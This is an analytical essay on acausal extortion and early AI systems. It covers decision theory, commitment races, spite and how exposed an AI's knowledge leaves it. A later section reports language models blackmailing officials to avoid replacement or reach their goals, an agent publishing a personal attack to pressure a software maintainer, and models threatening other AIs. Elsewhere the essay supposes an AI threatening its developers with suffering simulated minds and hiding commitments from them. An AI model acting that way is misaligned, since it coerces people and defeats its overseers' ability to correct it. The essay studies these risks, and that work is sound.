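Andrew Critch, who has proved theorems relevant to whether acausal trade is feasible, thinks the presence of many distant agents changes the problem, a view he calls acausal normalcy. In the usual stories, two parties simulate each other, and each simulation contains a further simulation, and so on. Critch objects that this is an inefficient way to reach agreement. Two agents can do better by writing arguments or formal proofs about each other, and some results in mathematical logic allow such proofs to finish in a few lines instead of going through endless levels.

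Critch also thinks it is inefficient to deal with distant agents one at a time. If there are a great many of them, an AI or a civilisation would do better to ask what they would broadly value or tolerate, because acting on the answer could win the approval of many of them at once. These agents might refuse to take part in certain kinds of trade, as countries do when they impose an embargo. Critch expects them to converge on norms that are general and easy to state, above all respect for boundaries. For example, he suggests that a civilisation should get another's consent before filling the other's surroundings with copies of itself. Such a norm would count against probable environment hacking. An agent that used it to take over young AIs would be breaking a rule that most others had reason to support, and its own demand would be one of countless peculiar ones.

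Critch concludes that acausal trade poses no powerful information hazard once one reasons about it clearly and carefully. If he is right, an AI that thinks the subject through has less to fear than one that stops at the idea of a single threatening simulator. But he strongly suspects that the norms he describes are not compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey automatically, and he doesn't think they remove the need for ordinary AI safety work.

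Acausal normalcy is in tension with the objection from ignorance, which holds that an AI cannot know what distant agents want. Critch thinks an AI could form a rough idea of what most of them want, at least when the wish is as simple as being left alone. If so, an AI might have reason to adjust its behaviour to agents it will never meet, and its developers could not be sure in advance that they would like the result. On both views, though, any single extorter's demand carries very little weight, because a demand peculiar to one agent is hard to guess and few others would support it.

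## Would the threat be carried out, and does refusing defeat it?

Suppose an early AI has worked out what a distant agent wants and refuses to do it. Punishing the AI would use computing power that the agent could put toward its own goals, and it could not undo a choice the AI has already made. If the agent would therefore not punish the AI, and the AI can foresee this, the AI has no reason to comply.

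### Why a threatener might not follow through

Game theorists call a threat non-credible if the threatener would rather not carry it out when the time comes. They identify such threats by backward induction, which means working out the last move and reasoning backward from it. In the earlier example, Alice threatens to press a button that would destroy Bob's $10,000 and cost her $500 unless he pays her $1,000. Alice moves last. If Bob refuses, pressing the button would only lose her $500, so she wouldn't press it. Bob can foresee this and will refuse, and because Alice can foresee his refusal, she has no reason to make the demand.

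Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reach the same result in a formal model. Their threatener cannot commit to acting after a refusal or to holding back after a payment, and can carry out the threat only once. If carrying it out would leave the threatener at all worse off, the threat extracts no money. If the threatener would benefit from acting, like a blackmailer who could sell the secret to a newspaper, the outcome depends on whether the number of rounds is fixed. When it is, the victim still pays nothing and the threatener acts. When the game can go on indefinitely, the victim may pay in instalments, and the prospect of the next one keeps the threatener from acting.

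A distant agent that gains nothing from cruelty is in Alice's position. Alice could make her threat credible by binding herself to carry it out. Suppose she connects the button to a timer that only Bob's payment can stop, and shows him the wiring. Bob must then choose between keeping $9,000 and keeping nothing, so he pays. This works only if Alice gives up her freedom to back down and Bob knows she has.

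*Factors of extortion scenarios* describes how threateners make their threats credible. They may carry out part of the threat or rely on a reputation for ruthlessness. Targets commit to refusing in similar ways. For example, the United States publicly declares that it never pays ransoms to terrorists, so paying one would damage its credibility. According to the essay, commitment is hard to demonstrate when a threat can take effect only long after the conflict is over.

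Making a threat credible is harder still when the parties have no contact. A distant agent could build a machine that automatically punishes refusers, but it couldn't show the machine to the AI. Punishing one simulated copy would not warn the original on Earth. The AI would have to infer from its own model of the agent that the agent had committed to punishing refusers.

Whether an accurate model of the agent would predict punishment depends on the agent's decision theory. As LessWrong's account of Roko's basilisk explains, an agent that follows causal decision theory treats the target's choice as independent of its own, so it won't waste resources on punishment. A target that could read the agent's source code would see this. An agent that follows a logical decision theory may have something to gain by punishing, because a target that models it accurately would foresee the punishment and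 may act differently as a result. This can hold even though the punishment comes too late to causally affect the target's choice. Backward induction leaves this out because it treats the final choice as having no bearing on earlier ones.

### Why a threatener would rather bluff

In a 2014 statement reproduced on LessWrong, Yudkowsky gave an argument that applies even to agents of this kind. He compared blackmail to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates. A blackmailing AI defects by letting its target believe in the punishment without ever using resources to carry it out. The target should therefore expect a bluff unless it knows the AI well enough to tell whether the AI would really punish or only appears ready to.

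This is why he said that nobody on Earth knew enough to become a target. He conceded that two AIs might overcome the obstacle if they knew each other very well and both badly wanted to cooperate, but he asked why a target would go to so much trouble to give a blackmailer a reason to act. He also said there were other obstacles, which he kept to himself in case his reasoning had a flaw, so readers cannot check that part of his case.

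A threat that might be a bluff is weaker, but it can still work. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a distant agent would impose a punishment of 1,000 units. The expected loss from refusing is 10 units, so the AI would refuse a demand if complying meant losing 20. If the punishment were 1,000,000 units, the expected loss would be 10,000 and the AI would comply. The distant agent also doesn't need the AI to be certain that it would carry out the threat. If punishing takes few resources and compliance is valuable to the agent, a policy of punishing could benefit it overall even if the policy made compliance only slightly more likely.

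Yudkowsky's reassurance depends on the limits of human minds. Wei Dai, the cryptographer who developed updateless decision theory, worries that it will stop holding once advanced AI exists. A system that could model a distant agent in detail might acquire the knowledge that humans lack. Dai thinks fully understanding the problem would require answering philosophical questions that people probably won't resolve soon without a superintelligence's help.

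An early AI falls between the two cases. It may be better than a human at imagining distant agents but still be unable to tell a commitment from a bluff. By Yudkowsky's argument, it then has a good reason not to comply, but it may not notice that reason. If it gives in to a bluff, the distant agent gets what it wants without having committed to the threat.

### How a policy of refusal can prevent a threat

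A threatener that can commit to carrying out its threat still needs a target that will give in. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a case they call the mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and an agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She doesn't want the information to come out, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and her predictions are always correct.

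CDT and EDT agents pay, because the program is already running when they receive the demand and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer targets them because she knows they reason this way. Both would gladly have paid beforehand for a way to bind themselves to refuse. An FDT agent refuses without one, because it compares a world in which its decision procedure pays and it loses $1,000 with a world in which the procedure refuses and the blackmailer never starts the program. The blackmailer therefore doesn't target it.

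The result can survive some errors of prediction. Suppose the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of the agents who would refuse. A policy of refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900 on average, while a policy of paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses even with the demand in front of it and the program running. The break-even error rate is 0.1 per cent, and above that the agent pays. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which it would pay, apparently a misprint for 0.11.)

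In general, an FDT agent in this position refuses only if the blackmailer's error rate is below the size of the demand divided by the threatened harm. This seriously limits FDT as a defense against acausal extortion, because the usual stories combine a moderate demand with an enormous punishment. If the punishment is a billion times worse than compliance, the agent refuses only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one refuser in a billion. Refusal is more attractive if giving in would become known and attract further demands. Still, FDT alone does not guarantee refusal, so developers who want an AI to refuse every such threat would have to train it to do so.

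Yudkowsky and Soares demonstrate another weakness of EDT with a case called XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't.

An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because paying is proof that her house is sound. But paying has no effect on the termites. If the chance of termites is 1 per cent, the expected damage is $10,000 whether or not she would pay. An agent who would pay also loses $1,000 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the house is sound, or $990 on average. CDT and FDT agents refuse. A distant agent could not send such a letter, but an AI that reasoned by EDT might make the same mistake without one. It might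 comply with an imagined demand because complying would be evidence of a good future, even if it did nothing to cause one.

In his 2010 reply to Roko, Yudkowsky called it obvious that an agent should take part in every beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at blackmail. According to LessWrong, nobody has yet formally defined this policy. No one has proved that agents with logical decision theories would give in to blackmail either.

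### Objections to functional decision theory

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal that rejected it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines a blackmailer who demands a single payment of $1 to keep a secret that would ruin the victim. The blackmailer predicts people's reactions extremely well, though not infallibly, and the victim is certain that nothing similar will ever happen again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the victim has already received the demand and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

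Some defenders of FDT reply that an agent who receives a demand can't be sure that the agent itself is real. It may be the blackmailer's model of the real agent, used to predict how that agent would respond. If the model refuses, the real agent never receives the demand. This is a good answer in the mechanical blackmail, where the model loses nothing by refusing. It helps less against a simulator that punishes copies for refusing. Refusal could protect the AI on Earth, but an AI concerned only with its own experiences would have no reason to accept the punishment.

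Schwarz also distinguishes the best choice in a given situation from the best kind of agent to build. An engineer might well want to build an agent that refuses blackmail, because others would then rarely attempt it. That agent wouldn't need to follow FDT, since a CDT agent proud enough to prefer ruining both parties to paying would deter blackmailers just as well. Elsewhere, Schwarz groups FDT with theories that develop the idea of binding oneself in advance. In these theories, an agent chooses the acts that successful agents are disposed to choose.

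Like the engineer, developers can shape an AI's dispositions before it considers any threat. They don't have to decide whether refusal would be rational once a threat was under way to want an AI that refuses. But Schwarz also points out that the best design depends on the environment, since somebody might set out to punish FDT agents. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no decision theory is safe from someone who punishes agents for using it. They claim only that FDT does better in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem itself, and they concede that they cannot yet define fairness precisely.

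MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and taking the right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion times, placed the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box. An FDT agent takes the left box anyway, because agents with that policy almost never find a bomb in it. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should choose the better outcome.

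The example is a weaker objection to refusing a distant threat, because the AI sees nothing like the bomb and can only conjecture that a threatener exists and has committed itself. MacAskill also objects that many predictions don't involve a model of the agent's reasoning, and this objection does apply. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On the most natural reading of FDT, an FDT agent ignores such a link because it is only a statistical correlation. A distant agent might likewise target early AIs because it believes that systems of that type tend to comply, in which case one AI's refusal would not deter it.

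MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign wherever a familiar one prints none, and vice versa. The two machines perform the same calculation if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, but different ones if it has its usual meaning. Whether a distant agent's rough model of an AI shares the AI's decision procedure may also be a matter of interpretation, and the FDT argument for refusing depends on whether it does.

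FDT has since gained some academic standing. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in *The Journal of Philosophy*, defends it with new counterexamples to CDT and EDT. Its version of FDT also relies on subjunctive dependence, the relation that MacAskill considers undefined.

### If the threatener commits first

In the mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer looks at the agent's policy and then decides whether to start the program. If she has instead already bound herself to start it against everyone, her behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Refusing then can't prevent her from starting the program, so even an FDT agent pays.

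*Factors of extortion scenarios* raises this problem for two agents that can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the threatener, foreseeing this, might give up. The essay calls it "just as plausible" that the threatener will verifiably commit to the threat and that the target, foreseeing that, will give in. According to the essay, even this idealised case has no obvious solution, and there is no clear reason why better prediction should favour either side.

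Yudkowsky proposes making early commitment unprofitable. He considers the ultimatum game, in which two players divide $10 if they agree on a split and get nothing if they don't. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair, but the other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5 in 6. The other player could then expect slightly less than $5, so the demand would gain them nothing, however early they committed to it. Yudkowsky himself could expect only about $3.33, less than the $4 he would get by giving in. He expects the correct version of this reasoning to apply to all such cases but offers no proof. His policy removes the motive to commit for a threatener that calculates what it would gain, but one that had committed without calculating would still carry out its threat.

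*Factors of extortion scenarios* also mentions an argument that the side worse at prediction has the advantage, because the better predictor can see the other side's commitments but not the reverse. This would favour an early AI over a distant superintelligence. The superintelligence could see that the AI would refuse, and the AI couldn't respond to commitments it couldn't detect. The essay suggests that a "dumb" policy of never giving in might therefore work well. The policy would offer less protection if speculating about the superintelligence's commitments could lead the AI to abandon it.

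Some powerful agents might choose not to make threats. An agent that judged its policy before knowing its place in the universe might consider itself as likely to be a target as a threatener. Carrying out threats destroys value, so if its decision is strongly correlated with others' decisions, it has reason to adopt a policy of never extorting anyone. According to the essay, this is a possible implication of updatelessness. This reasoning would not restrain an agent that took its own strength into account and was confident that nobody could threaten it, or one whose choices were only weakly correlated with others'.

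### How many AIs have to give in

A threatener that can't predict individual AIs may still know roughly what share of them comply. Suppose it gains 10 units when an AI complies and loses 1 unit punishing an AI that refuses. If a fraction p of AIs comply, its average gain per threat is 10p − (1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

If 100 of 1,100 threatened AIs comply, the threatener gains 1,000 units and spends 1,000 punishing the rest. If 110 comply, it gains 1,100 and spends 990. Ten more badly designed AIs therefore make it profitable to threaten all 1,100, and the 990 that rightly refused are punished. By the same arithmetic, an AI following a version of Yudkowsky's rule could give in to up to 1 in 11 demands without making threats profitable.

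The less an agent loses by punishing a refusal, the smaller the share of targets that must comply for its threats to produce a net gain. That share must exceed the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain from one target's compliance. If the agent loses 0.01 units per punishment and the gain is still 10, threats produce a net gain once more than 1 target in 1,001 complies. A distant agent that punishes only simulated copies might lose this little per punishment, although it would also have to use resources to create the copies.

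A threat is riskier to make if the target can retaliate. Alice risks $500 to gain $1,000, so if she could commit to her threat but not predict Bob's response, she would profit on average only if his chance of giving in was above one third. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a variant in which Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it in return, she risks $2,500, and the threat pays only if his chance of giving in is above 71 per cent. An early AI cannot retaliate, because nothing it does can reach a distant agent.

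Yudkowsky suggested in 2010 that a future AI with trustworthy values could remove the motive of real blackmailers by cancelling out whatever they had achieved. If it undid only nine-tenths of a gain of 10 units, the threatener would keep 1 unit from each AI that complied and still spend 1 unit on each that refused. The threatener would then gain overall only if more than half of its targets complied.

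A threatener that can predict well enough to pick out likely compliers, but not well enough to spare every refuser, is bad for both groups. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 AIs would comply, too few to make threatening all 1,000 worthwhile. The threatener has a rough test that picks out 40 of those 50, along with 95 of the 950 refusers. By threatening only these 135 AIs, it gains 400 units from the compliers and loses 95 punishing the refusers. It would have spared those refusers if it could predict perfectly, and it would have threatened no one if it couldn't predict who would comply.

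A badly designed early AI with real power might therefore hand over resources on Earth, whatever other AIs do. Enough such AIs would also make threats worthwhile against AIs that refuse. Many products can run on a single model, so one flaw in training could produce many compliant systems at once. But a distant agent would also consider early AIs on other worlds, and Earth's may be a tiny part of the total. Developers here could noticeably lower the overall share of compliant AIs only if developers elsewhere tended to make similar choices.

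Developers also have little incentive to take care. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes work against extortion as a public good, since every potential target benefits when threats stop being worthwhile, whoever did the work. A developer that builds AIs able to refuse does all of that work but gets only part of the benefit. If early AIs also face rival simulators with conflicting demands, each simulator gains less from its threat, so it needs a correspondingly larger share of AIs to comply for the threat to be worthwhile.

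### Impossible, rare or safe to ignore

These arguments don't show that acausal extortion is impossible. Backward induction rules it out if the threatener cannot bind itself and treats the target's choice as independent of its own, but not if the threatener binds itself or follows a logical decision theory. Yudkowsky's point about bluffing makes the threat harder to believe, but he allowed that two AIs that knew enough about each other might overcome a similar obstacle to cooperation. But no one has described a complete case in which a distant agent would gain by punishing a refusal and an early AI would have good reason to think so.

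The case that such threats are rare is stronger. A threatener needs a way to commit itself, targets that expect it to have done so, and enough compliance to make the threat worthwhile. Each requirement makes the threats less likely, but nobody has measured the level of compliance, and the 1-in-11 figure depends entirely on the assumed payoffs. Punishments could also be very uncommon even if threats were common and many AIs gave in, because a successful threat is never carried out.

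A competent agent can safely ignore a threatener that will recognise its refusal and act on that knowledge. It can also ignore one that doesn't exist, and an early AI may have no evidence for any particular threatener beyond its own imagination. Refusing is less safe if the threatener judges the agent by its type or has already committed to punishing everyone who refuses. Refusal may still be the best policy in those cases, because every AI that complies makes threats more worthwhile, but the AI that refuses could suffer for it. Developers also can't assume that an early AI will be competent.

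## Could an early AI make such threats itself?

An early AI that reasons badly about threats might make them as well as give in to them. It could simulate other agents and threaten them directly, or commit to punishing distant agents that it expects to model it. Either way, it would need a victim that can do something it wants, a way to punish, and a reason to carry out the punishment after a refusal.

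### Simulated agents as victims and hostages

An AI that simulates an agent has complete power over it and can end the simulation, restart it from an earlier point, or make the agent suffer. If the AI tells the agent what it wants, the two are in contact, so a threat would be ordinary extortion, not acausal extortion.

An early AI would seldom gain much from threatening the agents it simulates. A simulated agent can offer only its thinking, such as the solution to a problem or an honest account of what it knows. Suppose the AI simulates a scientist who refuses to finish a proof. Punishing her uses computing time and produces no proof, whereas restarting her from an earlier point and asking differently might produce one. Punishment makes sense only if other simulated agents will learn of it, or if the AI values punishing for its own sake.

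Simulated agents are more useful as hostages. An AI might tell its developers that it will simulate a million suffering minds unless they connect it to the internet. The developers can meet the demand, and the punishment takes only computing time. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, extortion works well only if the threat hurts the target much more than it hurts the threatener. In the paper's example, Alice has a button that destroys $20 of Bob's money for every $1 of her own. That ratio falls from 20 to 4.4 if Bob is certain to retaliate with his own button. An AI that could simulate minds with little computing power might have a far higher ratio against people who care about those minds, but its developers can retaliate by switching it off.

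### Punishing agents out of reach

A distant agent cannot switch the AI off, but the AI could gain from threatening it only if the AI's goal extends to places it can never causally affect. For example, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, gains if a distant agent makes some, while an AI that wants only its own developers' approval does not.

The punishment also has to harm something near the AI that the distant agent cares about. The AI might create minds of a kind the agent wants to protect and make them suffer, or run copies of the agent so that the agent fears being one of them. An agent that cares only about its own part of the universe, and is sure of where it is, has no reason to fear either threat. Copying a superintelligence would take far more computing power than an early AI is likely to have, although creating simpler minds to use as hostages might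 not.

As with any distant threat, the AI would follow through only if it had bound itself or used a logical decision theory, though a superintelligence might recognize this without proof. But an agent that gave in to one early AI could expect demands from countless others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers such "threat auctions", in which several extortionists try to outbid one another, and tentatively concludes that they don't work well. A target that faces more threats would lose more by giving in, which makes a general policy of refusal more attractive.

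### Commitment races

An AI might make such a threat anyway if it believed it had to commit before others did. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) describes this pressure on agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to a credible threat unless it is worried enough about its reputation.

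The game of chicken illustrates why these agents want to commit early. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each hopes the other will swerve. If one visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve. Suppose two AIs, A and B, are in a similar dispute over resources, and each can yield or hold firm. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

| | B yields | B holds firm |
|---|---|---|
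| **A yields** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **A holds firm** | 8, 2 | −20, −20 |

If A binds itself to hold firm and B learns of this before choosing, B gets 2 by yielding or −20 by holding firm. B therefore yields, and A gets 8 instead of the 5 it would get if both yielded.

B has the same incentive, and A may not know whether B has already bound itself. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it has, and that an unbound B would learn of A's commitment and yield. A's expected payoff from binding itself is then 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 20, or 5.2. If two unbound AIs would both yield, A's expected payoff from staying free is only 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 2, or 4.7. A therefore binds itself. If B makes the same estimate, it does so too, and both get −20, the worst outcome for each. With these payoffs, binding has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance that the other side is already bound is below 12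 per cent.

An AI that knew B reasoned exactly as it did would see the problem, because its own decision to bind itself would be strong evidence that B had done the same. But agents that reason similarly can still make incompatible commitments. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each study game theory for a while and then alter themselves to punish bullies heavily. One defines a bully as anyone who demands more than their share under the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

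These standards can conflict. Suppose the AIs have ten units of energy to divide. A gains 1 from each unit, while B gains 2 from each but can use only five. The Nash solution gives each AI five units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A about 6.67 units and B about 3.33, so each gains 6.67 out of a possible 10. If A insists on the second solution and B on the first, their demands exceed the supply by 1.67 units, and each regards the other as a bully. In Kokotajlo's story, the two AIs meet many years later and are locked into all-out war.

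In these races, being first depends on what each agent knows when it commits, rather than on which commits earlier in time. Agents that will never meet can race because each can learn about the other by thinking. The commitment can also be very general, and Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making a whole set of commitments at once. An agent that keeps thinking may discover that another has already committed and have to yield, so learning too early can harm it. An AI that had never considered distant agents would have no reason to enter such a race, which gives advocates of restriction an argument that doesn't depend on the AI being a victim.

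Kokotajlo worries most about an AI that commits itself while it is still immature. Everyone would be better off if all the agents learned more before committing, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the others. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have bound herself to any commitment she liked. An AI that can alter its own code might have that ability.

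One objection is that an AI foolish enough to fall for "commit now, before the others do" would also fall for many other arguments for haste and be too incompetent to hurt anyone. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't want to rely on it. He says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligence could resist acausal influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that the proposal could stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster. The author had already conceded that the proposal assumes both sides can think clearly about what to commit to, and a hasty early AI is the kind of system least likely to do that.

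### Spite and other traits that favour threats

Some AIs might carry out threats without having committed to do so, because they would enjoy the result or feel that the victim deserved it. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, has examined this possibility. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if it intrinsically values frustrating others' preferences, at least under some conditions. Such an agent minds a damaging conflict less, because it counts the other side's losses as gains.

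Suppose Alice values every dollar Bob loses at s dollars. If Bob refuses to pay, pressing the button costs her $500 and destroys his $10,000, so she will press it if s is above 0.05, and her threat is credible without any commitment. But if s is above about 0.056, she will also press the button after Bob has paid, because destroying his remaining $9,000 is worth more than $500 to her. Bob then has no reason to pay. In this example, general spite therefore helps an extorter only in the narrow range where s is between 0.05 and about 0.056.

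Vengefulness is more useful to an extorter. Macé and colleagues count vengefulness as spite when an agent intrinsically values harming those it believes have wronged it. If Alice saw refusal as a wrong, she would punish Bob for refusing and leave him alone if he complied.

Macé and colleagues describe several ways training might produce spite. An AI might gain from appearing willing to bear the costs of a fight, since others would then give in more often. If developers select whichever agent scores highest against its rivals, an agent can succeed directly by harming them. An AI might also copy vengeful behaviour from people, or generalise badly from milder lessons. For example, agents in training might all cooperate because each would punish any defection forever. As nobody defects, no agent carries out the punishment, so training never corrects its harshness.

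An AI could become spiteful in any of these ways without having read about acausal threats, so filtering out texts about them would not prevent spite. Macé and colleagues also mention risk-seeking and excessive concern for honour or status as traits that might make conflict more likely. They are not confident that developers could reduce spite in a misaligned AI. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* has since moved its emphasis from measuring dangerous traits to understanding and steering how they emerge, and it gives more attention to spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness.

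### Coercion by current language models

Researchers have measured ordinary coercion in language models. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models in fictional workplaces. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the company's finding that models from all developers sometimes acted harmfully, for example by blackmailing officials, when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or achieve their goals.

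Rates vary greatly with the model and the test. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Claude Opus 4 gave coercive responses in 1.5 to 3 per cent of runs, depending on how the prompt framed the situation, and Grok-4 did so in 4.5 to 7.5 per cent. GPT-4o gave none. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran blackmail and espionage scenarios from the Anthropic research 48 times and found only refusals, though a length limit cut some of them off midway. It concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

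Low scores on a test can also mislead. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios resembling the test, but still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Coercion has also occurred outside tests. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a software library, to pressure him into accepting code he had rejected.

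In other experiments, models varied in whether they made threats and kept commitments. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that some models threatened another AI in nearly every run when told to coerce it, while others almost never did. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models announced their intentions before acting in repeated games. The same model could always keep its word in one game and break it almost every time in another. Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, so a model might not believe a threat that another meant seriously.

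In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Conflict accelerated when both sides were highly credible, much as in a game of chicken where neither driver can swerve.

These studies are weak evidence about acausal threats. In each case the model could communicate with its target or observe what the target did, and the situation gave it a motive. None tested whether a model would bind itself to punish an agent whose existence it had only inferred. How often a model blackmails an engineer may not predict whether it would think of such a commitment and make it.

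### Binding a successor

A sceptic can reply that an early AI cannot credibly threaten anyone at a distance. It lacks the computing power to hold hostages on a large scale, and its developers can retrain it. A later AI might have the power, but it could review the earlier one's commitments and drop the foolish ones. A distant agent that foresaw this would ignore the early AI's threat.

This reply fails if the early AI can bind its successors. An AI that helped to build the next system could give it a goal of punishing certain agents. The successor would then be able to punish them and would not want to reconsider. A vengeful AI might pass on the same goal without deciding to enter a commitment race. Macé and colleagues expect preferences to last longer than other parts of an AI's behaviour, because agents generally try to preserve what they value. Developers could cause the same problem by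 giving an early system a badly chosen rule about threats, if later systems inherit that rule.

The sceptic's case is therefore strongest while people can still inspect and change what one AI passes to the next. A distant agent modelling the early AI would have to model its developers too, and would have little reason to comply if they were likely to find and remove the AI's commitment. That protection would be lost if the early AI could hide the commitment from its developers, or if they had handed over the design of its successors.

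## Does knowing more make an AI more exposed, or less?

An AI that has never thought about distant agents will neither obey them nor try to threaten them, which is the main argument for keeping it ignorant. But an AI may need to understand the subject to recognise a bad bargain. People who study acausal dealings disagree about which effect matters more, and the case for restriction depends on the answer.

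### An AI that cannot follow the threat

An AI that can't conceive of a distant agent, or can't see a connection between its own choice and the agent's, never concludes that it should comply with its threat. This is why Yudkowsky made an exception for AIs that cannot model a dangerous mind or consider logical decision theories. A distant agent that modelled such an AI accurately would have no reason to threaten it, because the threat couldn't change what the AI does.

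A developer could more easily keep an AI ignorant of logical decision theories than keep it from modelling other minds. Modelling other minds is a general skill. An AI uses it to guess what a customer means, how a rival will bid or whether an email is a fraud, so developers can't remove it without losing much of what makes the AI useful. Familiarity with logical decision theories is closer to an ordinary piece of knowledge, and developers could at least try to filter it out of the training data.

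Removing it would not stop every threat, though. Probable environment hacking can work on an AI that doesn't follow a logical decision theory, because even a CDT agent has a causal reason to comply if it believes it is probably a simulated copy. Such an agent also won't recognize the argument for a policy of refusal.

### When true information spoils a bargain

Nguyen made a different argument for ignorance in March 2024. She argued that true information can harm an agent because some cooperation depends on neither side knowing how things will turn out. In her example, two people who each risk losing all their money agree beforehand that if only one of them loses it, the other will share.

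Suppose Alice and Bob each have $100 and an independent 50 per cent chance of losing it. For each of them, the utility of money is its square root, so $100 is worth 10 units and $50 about 7.07. Without a deal, each expects 0.5 × 10, or 5 units. If they agree to pool their money and split what remains equally, they have a 25 per cent chance of both keeping their money and ending up with $100 each, and a 50 per cent chance that only one loses it and they end up with $50 each. Each therefore expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07, or about 6.04 units.

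Now suppose Alice finds out, before she agrees to anything, whether she will lose her money. She will want the deal only if she is going to lose the money. If Bob knows she has looked, he will take her willingness as proof that she has nothing to contribute. Pooling would then be worth only 3.54 units to him on average, so he will refuse. If he doesn't know, Alice will do better at his expense than she would have by dealing honestly.

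| | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree without looking | 6.04 | 6.04 |
| Alice looks and Bob knows it | 5 | 5 |
| Alice looks and Bob doesn't know it | 6.77 | 4.27 |

In ordinary life, Bob may know that Alice could easily look but not whether she has, so her looking may not affect his decision. Nguyen thinks that acausal dealings are different, and that it is very difficult to cheat in them without the other party knowing. She leaves out the details, but one possible reason is that Bob never observes Alice and has to decide by predicting how she reasons. If she would look first, an accurate prediction will include that. Alice then can't get 6.77 units, and by looking she gets 5 instead of 6.04. Nguyen worries that people with access to very capable AI will learn too much too quickly and ruin their chances of cooperating, which would be especially bad if it led to acausal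 conflict.

Nguyen acknowledges that, on some views, true information can never harm an agent that responds to it rationally. An updateless Alice could look, see that her money was safe, and share it anyway, because she would have chosen that policy beforehand. Bob could deal with her whether or not she had looked, and both would still expect 6.04 units. Nguyen finds this view somewhat plausible but wouldn't bet on it. In a LessWrong discussion of updatelessness, one commenter argued that a rational agent need never fear information unless some perverse agent specifically punishes it for having learned something. Acausal extortion may be that exception, because an extorter that threatens only AIs able to understand the threat comes close to doing this.

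However, Alice is harmed by learning a fact about her own prospects, and a filter on texts about acausal threats would not remove that kind of information. For an AI, the equivalent might be learning how much of the universe it will control, or how many other agents share its values. Alice's understanding of insurance and of how Bob thinks doesn't harm her, and she needs it to see why she shouldn't look. Nguyen's example therefore supports postponing certain discoveries, and it counts somewhat against removing decision theory from what an AI knows.

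### How a poor reasoner can be exploited

In their Manifund application, Nguyen, Cooper and Oesterheld argue that incompetence is the greater danger. They think an AI that is bad at decision theory, or that follows causal decision theory, is vulnerable to "acausal money pumps" that could leave it effectively unaligned. Even an AI with good values might lose all of humanity's resources this way.

A money pump is a series of deals that each look profitable to an agent but together leave it poorer. The application doesn't describe an acausal money pump. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, by Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, develops a related case, and *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) gives a simple version. A predictor who has read an agent's source code offers it two boxes, and the agent can take one or decline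 to play. The predictor has already forecast which box the agent would take, and has set the payoffs so that the agent loses $1 if it takes that box and gains $3 if it takes the other.

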